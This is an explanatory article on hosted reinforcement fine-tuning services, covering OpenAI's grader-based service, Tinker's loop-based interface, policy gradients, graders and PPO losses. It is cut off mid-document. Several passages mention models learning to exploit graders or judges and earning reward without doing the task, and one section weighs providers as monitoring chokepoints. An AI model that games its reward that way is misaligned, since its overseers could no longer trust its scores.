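# Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning services: how they work, what skill they still require, and whether providers can police them

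## What is a hosted reinforcement fine-tuning service?

A hosted reinforcement fine-tuning service lets a customer train an existing language model by rewarding good answers. The customer decides what counts as a good answer, and the provider supplies the graphics processors (GPUs), the software that spreads the work across them, and the engineers who keep both running. OpenAI opened such a service for its o4-mini model in May 2025 and is now closing it. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has offered a rather different service, called Tinker, since October 2025.

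A language model is a program with adjustable values, often many billions of them, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Fine-tuning means changing the weights of an already trained model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

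### Training by reward

OpenAI's guide to its service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the method as a cycle of sampling, grading and updating. Suppose a company wants a model to classify customer-support tickets as billing, login, fault or other. One ticket complains of a double charge and mentions a forgotten password in passing, and the company's staff would file it under billing. Training on this ticket goes as follows.

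1. The model answers the same ticket several times, say eight. Because it draws its tokens at random, the answers differ. Two end in "billing" and six in "login".
2. The grader, here a one-line comparison with the staff's label, gives each answer a reward: 1 for "billing" and 0 for anything else.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The difference is the answer's advantage: +0.75 for the two correct answers and −0.25 for the six wrong ones.
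4. The program changes the weights slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.
5. The changed model answers the next batch of tickets, and the cycle starts again.

In symbols, let x be the prompt, y₁ to yₙ the sampled answers, rᵢ the reward of answer yᵢ, r̄ the average reward of the group, and π(yᵢ | x) the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The simplest version of the method moves the weights in the direction

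(1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where the last term, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the probability of yᵢ fastest. Researchers call this a policy gradient, "policy" being their word for the model's rule for choosing outputs. Common variants such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also divide by the spread of the rewards and limit the size of each step.

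The advantage applies to the whole answer. If the model reasoned for three hundred tokens before it wrote "billing", the update makes all three hundred more likely, including the irrelevant ones. Only repetition over many tickets separates the useful reasoning from the rest. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ticket has no effect on the weights. OpenAI therefore warns customers that the method is useless for a model that already scores at the minimum or maximum, and that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve through it.

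In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the customer supplies prompts with the right answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce those answers token by token. The two methods differ less in implementation than this suggests. *OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026), an open system for training agents, feeds both methods the same sequences of tokens and changes only the numbers attached to them. In supervised training, each token of the demonstrated answer carries a positive weight. In reward training, each token the model generated carries an advantage, which may be negative, and the probability the model gave that token when generating it.

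Supervised training requires the customer to provide written answers, including the reasoning if that has to improve, while reward training needs only a way to recognise a good answer. Supervised training would probably do well enough for the support tickets if the staff have already labelled thousands of them. Reward training becomes worth its extra cost when the hard tickets depend on a chain of reasoning that nobody has written down.

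### What a team must run if it does this alone

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that before Tinker existed, post-training involved hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs, setting up software libraries, and debugging errors and failed runs. The company sells a solution to this problem, but engineers who build training systems describe the same burden in more detail.

The GPUs do two jobs. A sampling engine generates answers to many prompts at once. A training engine computes gradients and updates the weights, which for a large model means splitting the model over many GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that writing code for large numbers of GPUs normally takes highly specialised skills. In *MARLaaS*, a Huawei design for training many customers' models on shared machines, Yu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 16 accelerators (Huawei's counterpart of GPUs) for a model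 with 14 billion parameters, with 4 reserved for training, and 32 for a model with 32 billion, with 16 reserved for training. The rest were used for sampling.

Sampling gets so much hardware because it takes most of the time. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task, including any use of tools. Yu and colleagues report that rollouts take 10 to 100 times as long as the weight updates. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) puts rollouts at about 80% of the total time in reasoning tasks and 50% in tasks that involve tools. The Huawei team trained only small additions to each model, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of figures.

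The two engines also have to wait for each other, because the sampler cannot start the next batch until the new weights arrive, and the trainer cannot start until it has the answers. A team that rents GPUs by the hour pays for this idle time. In a conventional arrangement with separate engines and one task at a time, Yu and colleagues found that accelerators were idle for 73% to 93% of a run that trained a search agent. They used this arrangement as the baseline for their own system, and another team might have tuned it better.

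After every update, the service must copy the new weights from the training engine to the sampling engine. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is two terabytes per update. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on training a model of that size, describes a purpose-built system that does this in under a second. Mistakes at this step can be hard to notice. Zhu and You warn that if the sampler reads half-updated weights, or if nobody records which version of the model produced which answer, it becomes hard to tell what the training is doing, because the policy gradient above assumes that the answers came from the current model. Some systems save time by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model, but the final model may be worse if the lag grows too long.

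The team also has to prepare for breakdowns. It needs checkpoints, which are copies of the trained parameters saved during a run, so that a crash does not send it back to the beginning. *Laminar* (2025) concerns runs on thousands of GPUs that last for weeks or months, where hardware faults are inevitable. In the systems available at the time, the failure of one sampling machine could force the entire job to restart from its last checkpoint, and a single rollout lost in the crash might have taken hours to generate. Most fine-tuning is far smaller and will fail less often, but the team still has to write the recovery code or find someone else's. In August 2026, *Belayer* (2026) still presented recovery across sampling, training and the software that the model interacts with as a research contribution.

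A hosted service manages the GPUs, the training and inference engines, the transfer of weights between them, checkpoint storage and recovery from failures. The customer still has to choose the task, provide the data and define the reward, all of which take skill.

### Two designs

In a grader-based service, the customer supplies data and a scoring rule, and the provider runs the whole training loop. In a loop-based service, the customer's own program runs the loop and calls the provider to generate answers, compute gradients or update the weights.

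OpenAI's service is grader-based, and *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists fine-grained labelling decisions among its main uses. To train the ticket sorter, the company would prepare two files, one for training and one for validation, with a ticket and the staff's label for it on each line. It would pick a ready-made grader that checks whether the model's label matches the staff's, upload everything and start the job. OpenAI's platform then samples answers from the model, grades them and updates the model until the data run out or the company stops the job at a checkpoint. The company writes no training code and uses the finished model through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

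With Tinker, the company would write a Python script and run it on an ordinary computer without a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the front page of the service's documentation, lists the calls the script can make. For each batch of tickets, the script calls `sample` to get eight answers per ticket, compares them with the staff's labels, and computes the advantages itself. It passes the answers and advantages to `forward_backward`, and the provider's GPUs compute the gradients. `optim_step` then updates the weights, and `save_state` stores a checkpoint. If the company wants to use another formula for the advantages, or to skip tickets on which all eight answers agree, it edits its script. The documentation says that the service is not a "magic black box" that makes fine-tuning easy.

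| Task | Team working alone | Grader-based service | Loop-based service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Team | Provider | Provider |
| Sampling engine | Team | Provider | Provider |
| Training engine | Team | Provider | Provider |
| Moving new weights to the sampler | Team | Provider | Provider |
| Storing checkpoints | Team | Provider | Provider, when the customer's code requests it |
| Recovery from hardware failures | Team | Provider | Provider |
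| Training loop | Team | Provider | Customer |
| Computing the reward | Team | Provider, by the customer's rule | Customer |
| Data | Team | Customer | Customer |

### Open-weight models and LoRA adapters

The two companies also offer different kinds of models for training. OpenAI's reinforcement service works only on o4-mini, whose weights OpenAI does not release, so the customer's version runs only on OpenAI's servers. Tinker works on open-weight models, whose trained parameters the public can download, such as the Qwen, Llama and Kimi families. Thinking Machines Lab also lets customers download the models they have trained and run them elsewhere. Neither the grader-based nor the loop-based design requires these choices, but they matter a good deal for what a provider can control after training.

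Tinker does not change the open-weight model itself. It trains a LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation), a small set of added parameters, while the base model stays fixed. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, called matrices, that transform one list of numbers into another. Where the base model multiplies an input x by a matrix W, the adapted model computes

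y = Wx + s · B(Ax)

Here A and B are two thin matrices, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a common adapter size (a "rank" of 16), A and B together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

Adapters save considerable hardware, partly because several teams customising the same model can share one copy of its core parameters and keep only their adapters separate (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service*, 2025). Thinking Machines Lab believes that an adapter learns as well as a fully retrained model for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

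### From answering to acting

The ticket sorter only labels each ticket, and a person or another program does the rest. An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by using tools. Suppose the company lets the model look up the customer's account, issue a refund, write to the customer and close the ticket, and rewards it only if the customer does not complain again within a week. Training then requires an environment, which is software that sets the task, responds to the model's actions and reports the outcome.

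A single rollout may then contain dozens of the model's actions, with the environment's responses in between. Zhu and You apply the training signal only to the tokens that the model wrote, and treat account records, error messages and other tool outputs as context. The rest of the cycle is unchanged, so the program that trained a model to label tickets can also train it to handle them, given a different environment and reward.

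This is why the services matter for AI safety. One way to regulate AI would be to allow tool-like systems, which answer and advise, and to forbid or license systems that act on their own. For open-weight models, the strength of such a rule would depend on how hard they are to retrain, because a developer cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded. The rule would mostly hold if turning a model into an agent took a specialist team and a cluster of GPUs, since few people would manage it. But if one programmer could do it with a script and a credit card, the rule would control little beyond the form in which the developer released the model.

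Hosted services clearly reduce the infrastructure part of that difficulty. There is also good reason to think reward training is the relevant method, since *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* credits it with improving models' use of tools and reports that leading models rely on it for agentic tasks such as coding and search. Neither point shows that an outsider with a modest budget can get the same result from a given open-weight model.

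A hosted service also puts a company between the customer and the trained model. The provider's machines compute every gradient, so the provider can observe the training and refuse it. If most training of a given kind had to pass through a few such companies, they would form a monitoring chokepoint. That condition is doubtful, because anyone with enough GPUs can train a downloaded model with open software and no training provider.

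### The first services, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI announced a Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program in December 2024, on the second day of its "12 Days of OpenAI" product announcements. The program gave selected organisations early access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*, the demonstrations used o1-mini, a small reasoning model, and OpenAI planned a wider release for early 2025.

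The release came slightly later, on 7 May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The service covered o4-mini and was open to organisations that had verified their identity with OpenAI. The company's *Fine-tuning updates*, a forum post for developers, noted that customers could fine-tune one of its reasoning models for the first time.

Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker on 1 October 2025 as a private beta, with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families. Early users included Stanford University and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. On 12 December 2025 the company dropped the waiting list and opened the service to everybody, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*. That day the company also added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model built for long reasoning and tool use.

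Others have since adopted the design. Fireworks AI's *Core concepts* describes a service in which a Python loop on the customer's laptop drives training on remote GPUs, and its sample code imports the `tinker` library. By July 2026, *JoyNexus* (2026), which extends the approach to models that control robots, referred to "Tinker-style" systems as an established class.

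## How does training work when the customer supplies only data and a scoring rule?

In a grader-based service, the customer can specify what the model should learn only through two data files, a scoring rule and a few settings. OpenAI no longer admits new users to its service, but existing customers can still start jobs. Its documentation describes one job from the first file to the finished model.

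In OpenAI's example job, a fictional company called Copernicus has to answer questions about its security practices, and it trains o4-mini to answer them in line with its internal security policy. Each answer has a `compliant` field, which is "yes", "no" or "needs review", and an `explanation` field, which gives the reason in a sentence or two.

### The files

The service trains the model on the training file and measures its progress on the validation file. Each line holds a prompt, such as "Do you have a dedicated security team?", and any extra fields the grader needs. In this example, the extra fields are the correct label and a reference explanation, and only the grader uses them.

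OpenAI accepts at most 50,000 training examples and 1,000 validation examples, and screens both files automatically before training. It recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. Even a hundred prompts may yield thousands of scored answers, because the model answers each prompt several times and the service can go through the file repeatedly.

In the sample files, each prompt contains only the question, and the text of the security policy appears only in the grader's instructions. At the start, o4-mini can therefore only guess what Copernicus does, and it has to learn the company's practices from the reward for each answer. A real customer would probably put the policy in the prompt.

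### The grader

OpenAI's *Graders* describes four basic types of grader, which normally give scores between 0 and 1, and a fifth that combines them.

| Type | What it computes | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|
| String check | 1 if the answer equals, contains or differs from a given text, as the customer chooses, and otherwise 0 | Gives no partial credit |
| Text similarity | The overlap between the answer and a reference text | Ten standard measures, most of which count shared words or phrases |
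| Python code | Whatever number the customer's function returns | 256 kB of code, 2 minutes, 2 GB of memory, 2 processor cores, no network access |
| Model as judge | A score from a second model that follows the customer's written instructions | Nine OpenAI models to choose from |
| Weighted combination | A formula over the scores of other graders | Arithmetic and eight functions, such as minimum and logarithm |

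A string check suits the support tickets of the previous section, which have only four possible labels, but works badly when a correct answer can be worded in several ways. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* trains o4-mini to name the most likely outcome of a medical case, and gives the example of a model answering "gouty arthritis" when the reference answer is "gout". OpenAI first tried a grader that weighted text similarity at 85% and exact match at 15%. The reward stagnated, and OpenAI concluded that the signal was not rich enough for the model to learn from. Text similarity can mislead here because two names for one disease may share no words, and the names of two different diseases may share most of theirs.

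A Python grader is a function that receives the model's answer and the extra fields from the data file. It can check a calculation or test whether a database query is well formed, using a fixed set of installed libraries. It cannot look anything up online or call another model. If the function crashes, the answer scores 0, and if it crashes too often, the whole job fails.

A judge model scores answers that code cannot assess. For Copernicus, the judge is GPT-4o, and its instructions contain the security policy, a five-level scale from 0 to 1, and several sample answers with their correct scores. OpenAI recommends first testing such a judge on answers that human experts have already graded, because the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The customer can also validate a grader and run it on a single answer before paying for training.

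Copernicus needs a string check for the label and a judge for the explanation. The reward is

0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × explanation

### One update, worked through

The job request specifies the two files, the base model, the grader and the required answer format. OpenAI's platform then samples several answers to each prompt. Suppose it samples four answers to the question "Does Copernicus encrypt data in transit (while the data travel over a network)?" The policy mentions encryption of stored data but not of data in transit, so the correct label is "needs review".

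| Answer | Label score | Explanation score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Needs review": the policy does not mention encryption in transit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | +0.4375 |
| "Needs review": all data is protected with encryption | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | +0.1875 |
| "Yes": Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1875 |
| "No": data is not encrypted in transit | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4375 |

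The last three explanation scores come from the sample scores in OpenAI's instructions to the judge. The first is an assumed score for an explanation that is correct but leaves out the encryption of stored data. The mean reward is (0.875 + 0.625 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.4375, and subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages.

OpenAI discloses only that it applies "policy-gradient updates". Subtracting the group's mean, used here as an illustration, is a common way to do this, but OpenAI may use a different baseline or rescale the result.

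The second answer has the right label and a nearly worthless explanation, yet its advantage is positive, so training reinforces the bad explanation along with the label. The customer can prevent this by making the reward the product of the two scores. The four rewards then become 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The advantages are +0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, so training no longer reinforces the second answer. In a grader-based service, the customer steers training mainly through the reward formula.

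As with the support tickets, the model would learn nothing from four equal rewards, even if the answers differed in quality. Under the original formula, a right label with a worthless explanation earns 0.5, and so does a wrong label with a perfect explanation. A group of only these two kinds of answer would leave the weights unchanged.

### Checkpoints and deployment

While the job runs, the customer can track the average reward on the training and validation data, the number of reasoning tokens, grading errors and the time each stage takes. OpenAI reproduces a record from step 10 of a real 20-step job. The average reward was 0.42 on the training prompts and 0.68 on the validation prompts. The token counts imply about 500 scored answers in that step, with about 3,300 reasoning tokens each. The step took about 12 minutes: 227 seconds for sampling, 402 for training and 102 for validation. At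 that pace, the whole job would have taken about four hours.

Training took longer than sampling here, the reverse of what Yu and colleagues found. OpenAI's record does not show how many GPUs were assigned to each stage, so the two results are hard to compare.

The training reward can vary between steps because each batch contains different questions, so OpenAI treats the validation reward as the steadier measure. The service saves a full checkpoint at each validation and keeps the three with the highest validation reward. The customer can pause the job, test the current model on other questions, and then resume or stop training.

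Finally, OpenAI runs safety checks on the model. If it passes, the customer receives a model name to use in requests. OpenAI still advises customers to inspect the model's answers before relying on it, because a high validation reward may only mean that the model has learned to get high scores from the grader rather than to answer well.

### When the method works

OpenAI's conditions for success follow mostly from the arithmetic above. First, the model must already succeed sometimes, and learning is slow if it very rarely does. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, the model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the service samples eight answers. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so about 92% of such groups give the model nothing to learn from. With a success rate of 30%, about 94% of the groups contain a correct answer.

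Partial credit makes this condition easier to meet. In the Copernicus example, the two answers with the wrong label still earned different rewards, so the model could learn something from them even if no answer had the right label. OpenAI therefore recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve. But partial credit has to track real progress, as the medical example shows.

Scores must also vary between answers to the same question. OpenAI checks whether the base model's average score lies between the minimum and the maximum, but a model can pass this check without any such variation. If it always answers 60% of the questions correctly and always fails the other 40%, its average is 0.6, but all its answers to any given question receive the same reward. Hang and Zhou (2025), two members of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, give a better test in their talk *Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning*,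 which is to sample answers to the same question repeatedly and see whether the best score improves with more attempts.

The third condition is that lucky guesses should rarely earn a high reward. With three labels, a random guess is right a third of the time, and the update after a correct guess reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it. OpenAI recommends dividing broad classes into narrower ones or replacing multiple choice with open answers. Its example only partly follows this advice, since half of the reward depends on a choice among three labels.

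Qualified experts should also agree on the answers. Suppose half of Copernicus's reviewers mark every gap in the policy as "no" and the other half as "needs review". Over many such questions, the two labels earn the same average reward, and training pushes the model back and forth between them. OpenAI proposes that experts answer independently, using only the instructions and information the model receives. Otherwise, they might agree because of something they all know about the company that the model can't learn from the prompt.

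### What the customer cannot change or see

Besides supplying the data and the grader, the customer can adjust a few settings. OpenAI lets customers choose the batch size, the number of passes through the data, how often validation runs, and how much reasoning the model does. They can also scale the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the amount of computation used to explore different answers.

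The update rule is fixed and largely undisclosed. A customer cannot use a different formula for the advantages, combine supervised and reward training in one run, add a step to the loop, inspect the gradients or download the trained weights. If a run fails, the customer has to infer the cause from rewards, error counts and sample answers, and can respond only by changing the data, the grader or the settings.

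One early user, a safety researcher who tried the service about a month after its launch, found the graders fairly general in practice and the interface reasonable, but the service slow. A nearly minimal job, with 14 training prompts, 6 validation prompts and a single pass, took two hours. Training should have needed about 20 minutes, and start-up, data checks and the final safety evaluation took up the rest. Even at a high usage tier, the default limit was four jobs a day, which made debugging a grader by trial and error slow.

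The same user trained o4-mini to write jokes on 300 AI-related topics. The reward multiplied one judge's score for humour by another's for relevance, with a penalty for length. After nearly five passes through the data, the reward had risen only a little. The user did not find the jokes very funny. They tended to be lists of references to the topic, probably because the relevance judge scored such lists highly. This was a casual experiment with a subjective reward, so it is weak evidence of how well the service trains on suitable tasks, but it shows that a customer can complete a run without getting a useful model.

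The user also found that a model already trained by reinforcement could be trained further but not used as a judge. An OpenAI employee had told a customer on the company's forum that supervised fine-tuned models should work as judges. The documentation supports the user's account, since the nine models it permits as judges are all standard OpenAI models.

### External graders, tools and multi-step tasks

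The public version of OpenAI's service can train a model to write a tool call. The customer lists the available tools with each training example, and the grader examines the call. In an example from OpenAI, one string check tests whether the model chose the right tool, another tests the arguments, and each counts for half of the reward. An exact comparison can be too strict for the arguments, because it rejects 1 where the reference has 1.0. OpenAI suggests using a similarity measure or a judge for them instead.

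But an agent has to do more than write correct calls. In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, another talk by OpenAI staff, Zi and Hang explain that the regular service cannot train an agent, because an agent has to use its tools during training to learn which calls lead to success. For the support agent in the previous section, the service could reward a well-formed request for the customer's account, but it could not run the request, show the model the account, and then reward a sensible decision about the refund.

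OpenAI built an extension called Agent RFT for such tasks. During a rollout, the model sends its tool calls to the customer's servers, which return the results. When the rollout ends, OpenAI's system sends the final answer to another web address run by the customer, which returns the reward. All calls in one rollout carry the same identifier, so the customer can tell simultaneous rollouts apart and grade the whole sequence of actions, for instance by deducting points for unnecessary calls. Hang and Zhou say this was the first time OpenAI had let its models interact with the outside world during training.

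Zi and Hang demonstrated the extension on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations with figures from financial reports. They made the task harder by withholding the relevant report, so the model had to find it among 2,800 documents, using at most ten tool calls to search the collection, list files or open a document. Over about 50 training steps, the average score from the judge on the validation questions rose from 0.53 to 0.65, while the model used fewer tool calls and reasoning tokens. This is a single run that the seller chose to present, but it shows that a grader-based service can train on multi-step tasks.

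The extension gives some of the infrastructure work back to the customer, who has to run the environment. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) for every rollout so that commands in one rollout would not affect the others. A company that cannot build something similar gains little from having OpenAI manage the GPUs.

Access was also limited. In May 2025, OpenAI told customers that it did not support graders outside its own systems. According to youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog, OpenAI announced on 6 October 2025 that custom graders were in beta and that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was in private beta. Hang and Zhou told interested customers to contact their account director. OpenAI's public documentation still lists only o4-mini and the five grader types above, none of which can call an outside server. An ordinary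 customer could train a model on single answers, including single tool calls, but only customers whom OpenAI admitted could use multi-step training with external rewards.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's versions

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes nearly the same service on Microsoft's cloud, with the same basic types of grader. In this service, o4-mini is generally available and GPT-5 is in private preview. Some limits are tighter, with one processor core for Python graders instead of two and only GPT-4o and o3-mini available as judges. A grader that calls an outside server is also in private preview, and Microsoft has not published its interface. The guide warns that if the training and validation rewards move far apart, the model may be exploiting the grader.

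Amazon's version runs on Bedrock, its platform for hosted models. *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the same division of labour. It covers Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The advice on suitable tasks is also similar. If rewards are consistently zero, the customer should try supervised training first, and if they are above 95%, reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary.

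Amazon says it uses GRPO, the variant that usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the Copernicus example, the standard deviation is about 0.34, so the advantages would become roughly +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. This means a group with small differences between its rewards can move the weights about as much as a group with large ones. Amazon's customers can account for this when they design a reward, but OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm, so its customers don't know whether this applies to them.

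Amazon also gives the customer more freedom over the reward. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the customer's code runs on Lambda, a service for running small programs on demand, and can take up to 15 minutes and call external services. For example, it could send an answer to another company's model for grading, which OpenAI's public service does not allow. AWS's *RFTHyperParameters* shows that customers can also set the learning rate directly and choose how many answers the model generates per prompt.

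Amazon has a separate product, SageMaker AI, for agents that call tools and act on the results. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* lists resolving support tickets as one use, and warns that an agent with more possible actions has more ways to earn the reward without doing the task.

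## How does training work when the customer writes the training loop?

If Copernicus moved its project from OpenAI to a loop-based service such as Tinker, it would keep the security questions, the reference labels and the grading code on its own computer. It would also have to switch from o4-mini to an open-weight model, such as a Qwen model, and write a short Python script to train it.

### Four calls and a loop

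Thinking Machines Lab builds Tinker's interface around four functions.

- `sample` generates answers to a prompt. With each token, it returns the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token.
- `forward_backward` runs the model over a batch of answers and computes the gradients. The weights stay the same, and the gradients from several calls add up.
- `optim_step` changes the adapter's weights, using the gradients collected so far.
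- `save_state` stores a checkpoint, from which `load_state` can resume the run later.

The simplified Python loop below would train a model on Copernicus's questions. The comment on each line shows whether the customer or the provider does the work.

```
trainer = create_lora_training_client(model, rank=32)  # provider: adds a new adapter to a loaded model

for step, batch in enumerate(batches):                 # customer: picks the next questions
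    sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client()  # provider: copies the adapter to the samplers
    data = []                                          # customer
    for question in batch:                             # customer
        answers = sampler.sample(question, n=4)        # provider: generates four answers
        rewards = [grade(question, a) for a in answers]  # customer: runs the grader
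        mean = sum(rewards) / 4                        # customer: computes the baseline
        for a, r in zip(answers, rewards):             # customer
            data.append((question, a.tokens, a.logprobs, r - mean))  # customer: attaches the advantage
    grads = trainer.forward_backward(data, "importance_sampling")    # provider: computes gradients
    update = trainer.optim_step(learning_rate)         # provider: changes the adapter
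    wait_for(grads, update)                            # customer
    if step % 20 == 0:                                 # customer: decides when to save
        trainer.save_state()                           # provider: stores a checkpoint
```

The `grade` function can be any code the customer's computer can run. It can search a database, start another program or ask another company's model for a score, none of which OpenAI's public service allows in a Python grader. The training program retrain, which can use local GPUs or Tinker, divides the work the same way. According to retrain's *Backends*, the dataset, reward scoring and tokenizer (which turns text into tokens) stay on the user's computer, and only sampling and gradient updates happen remotely.

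The line that creates the sampler is easy to overlook, but it has to be inside the loop. `optim_step` changes the adapter in the training engine, while the sampling engine reads only exported copies of it. Zhu and You use the same arrangement in OpenTinker. If the script created the sampler only once, before the loop, it would keep grading answers from the untrained model.

Each training call immediately returns a "future", a placeholder for a result that will arrive later, so the script can send more requests while it waits. Fireworks AI, whose service works similarly, warns that a run can fail without showing any error if the script never collects these results.

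The script sends each answer to the provider as a sequence of tokens. For reward training, Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* specifies three inputs for every position in the sequence: the next token, the log-probability recorded during sampling, and the advantage. Copernicus's best answer in the earlier example had an advantage of +0.4375, so each of its tokens gets 0.4375. The question's tokens get 0 and do not affect the update. If the model used tools, the script would also assign 0 to the tools' outputs. It could give different advantages to tokens in the same answer, for instance to penalise one pointless search in an otherwise successful rollout.

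Thinking Machines Lab sums the loss over all tokens instead of averaging it, so a 3,000-token answer contributes ten times as many terms as a 300-token one. A customer who wants long and short answers to count equally can divide each advantage by the answer's length.

### The loss functions

The simple policy gradient assumes that the current model wrote the answers. In practice, the probabilities in the sampling engine and the training engine often differ. Tinker's basic loss for reward training, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Importance Sampling* sets out, corrects for this with a ratio. For one answer, it is

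L_IS = − Σₜ ρₜ Aₜ, where ρₜ = p(xₜ) / q(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and Σₜ means the sum over all positions. q(xₜ) is the probability the sampling engine gave this token when it generated the answer, and p(xₜ) is the probability the training engine gives it now, both given the text before it. Aₜ is the token's advantage, and ρₜ is the ratio of the two probabilities. The sum has a minus sign because the training software minimises losses, but the aim is to maximise the sum.

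Suppose that a token in Copernicus's best answer had a probability of 0.20 during sampling and has a probability of 0.25 now. The ratio is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, and the token contributes 1.25 × 0.4375 = 0.547 to the sum. The current model would produce this token more often than the sampler did, so the batch contains too few examples of it, and the ratio makes each one count for a quarter more. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the update is the ordinary policy gradient.

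An exact correction for a whole answer would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. The product can be extreme even when each ratio is close to 1. If each of 3,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 20, and that one answer could dominate the batch. Tinker avoids this by correcting each token separately, but this is an approximation that works best when the model has changed little since sampling.

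A large ratio can still produce a large and harmful update. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits this risk by clipping the ratio. The loss in Thinking Machines Lab's *PPO* is

L_PPO = − Σₜ min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aₜ )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε_low or above 1 + ε_high with the nearer limit. The min function takes the smaller of the two products. Both ε values default to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 unless the customer changes them.

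In the example, clipping lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 1.2. The two products are 1.25 × 0.4375 = 0.547 and 1.2 × 0.4375 = 0.525, and PPO uses the smaller one. Although the two values are close, the clipped value no longer depends on the token's current probability, so its gradient is zero and the token has no further influence on the update. The token's probability has already risen by 25% since sampling, and PPO will not use the same answer to raise it further.

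If the advantage were −0.4375, the two products would be −0.547 and −0.525. PPO would use −0.547, which still depends on the current probability, so the update would make the token less likely. Clipping therefore stops an update only when the probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours.

Thinking Machines Lab offers several variations on this idea. CISPO also clips the ratio but uses the clipped value as a fixed weight, so the token in the example would still be reinforced, with a weight of 1.2. GSPO clips one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token.

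Customers can also write their own loss with `forward_backward_custom`. The provider runs the model and returns the log-probabilities, and the customer's computer calculates the loss and how it changes with each log-probability. The provider uses these results to compute the gradients for the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation* notes that this is slower because the model has to process the data an extra time. But it allows the loss to compare several answers, which some methods for learning from human preferences require.

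### Why the two probabilities differ

One cause is that the weights have changed since sampling. Generating answers is slow, so a customer may use the same batch for several updates. After the first update, the training engine's weights differ from the ones that generated the answers. The same happens if the script samples the next batch while the current update is still running.

The probabilities can differ even when both engines have the same weights. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* lists differences in number formats, low-level GPU programs and how the engines split the work. The effect can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different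 expert. A change from 0.20 to 0.25, as in the example, would more likely come from weight updates than from rounding.

Thinking Machines Lab works out what happens if a customer ignores the difference and uses the simple policy gradient with raw rewards. If r is the reward, r̄ the average reward and E_q the average over answers from the sampler, then

E_q[ r ∇log p ] = E_q[ (r − r̄) ∇log p ] − r̄ ∇KL(q‖p)

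KL(q‖p) measures how far the sampler's probabilities are from the trainer's. When rewards are positive, the last term pulls the trained model back towards the sampler's probabilities, however good its answers were. This pull grows with the gap between the two sets of probabilities and can make training unstable. Subtracting the average reward, as Copernicus's script does, removes this term. The remaining term is still not the true policy gradient, because the answers came from q. The ratio is needed to correct for that.

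Providers also try to reduce the difference at its source. Fireworks AI says that it uses matching number formats and GPU programs in both engines and makes the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts. It then runs the same text through both engines to measure the remaining gap. *MinT* (2026), from the research group Mind Lab, describes a Tinker-compatible service that also records the choice of experts. If the trainer cannot reproduce the choice for a token, the service leaves that token out of the update. The provider's engineering affects how well the customer's loss function works, even though it doesn't change the function itself.

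### How customers share one model

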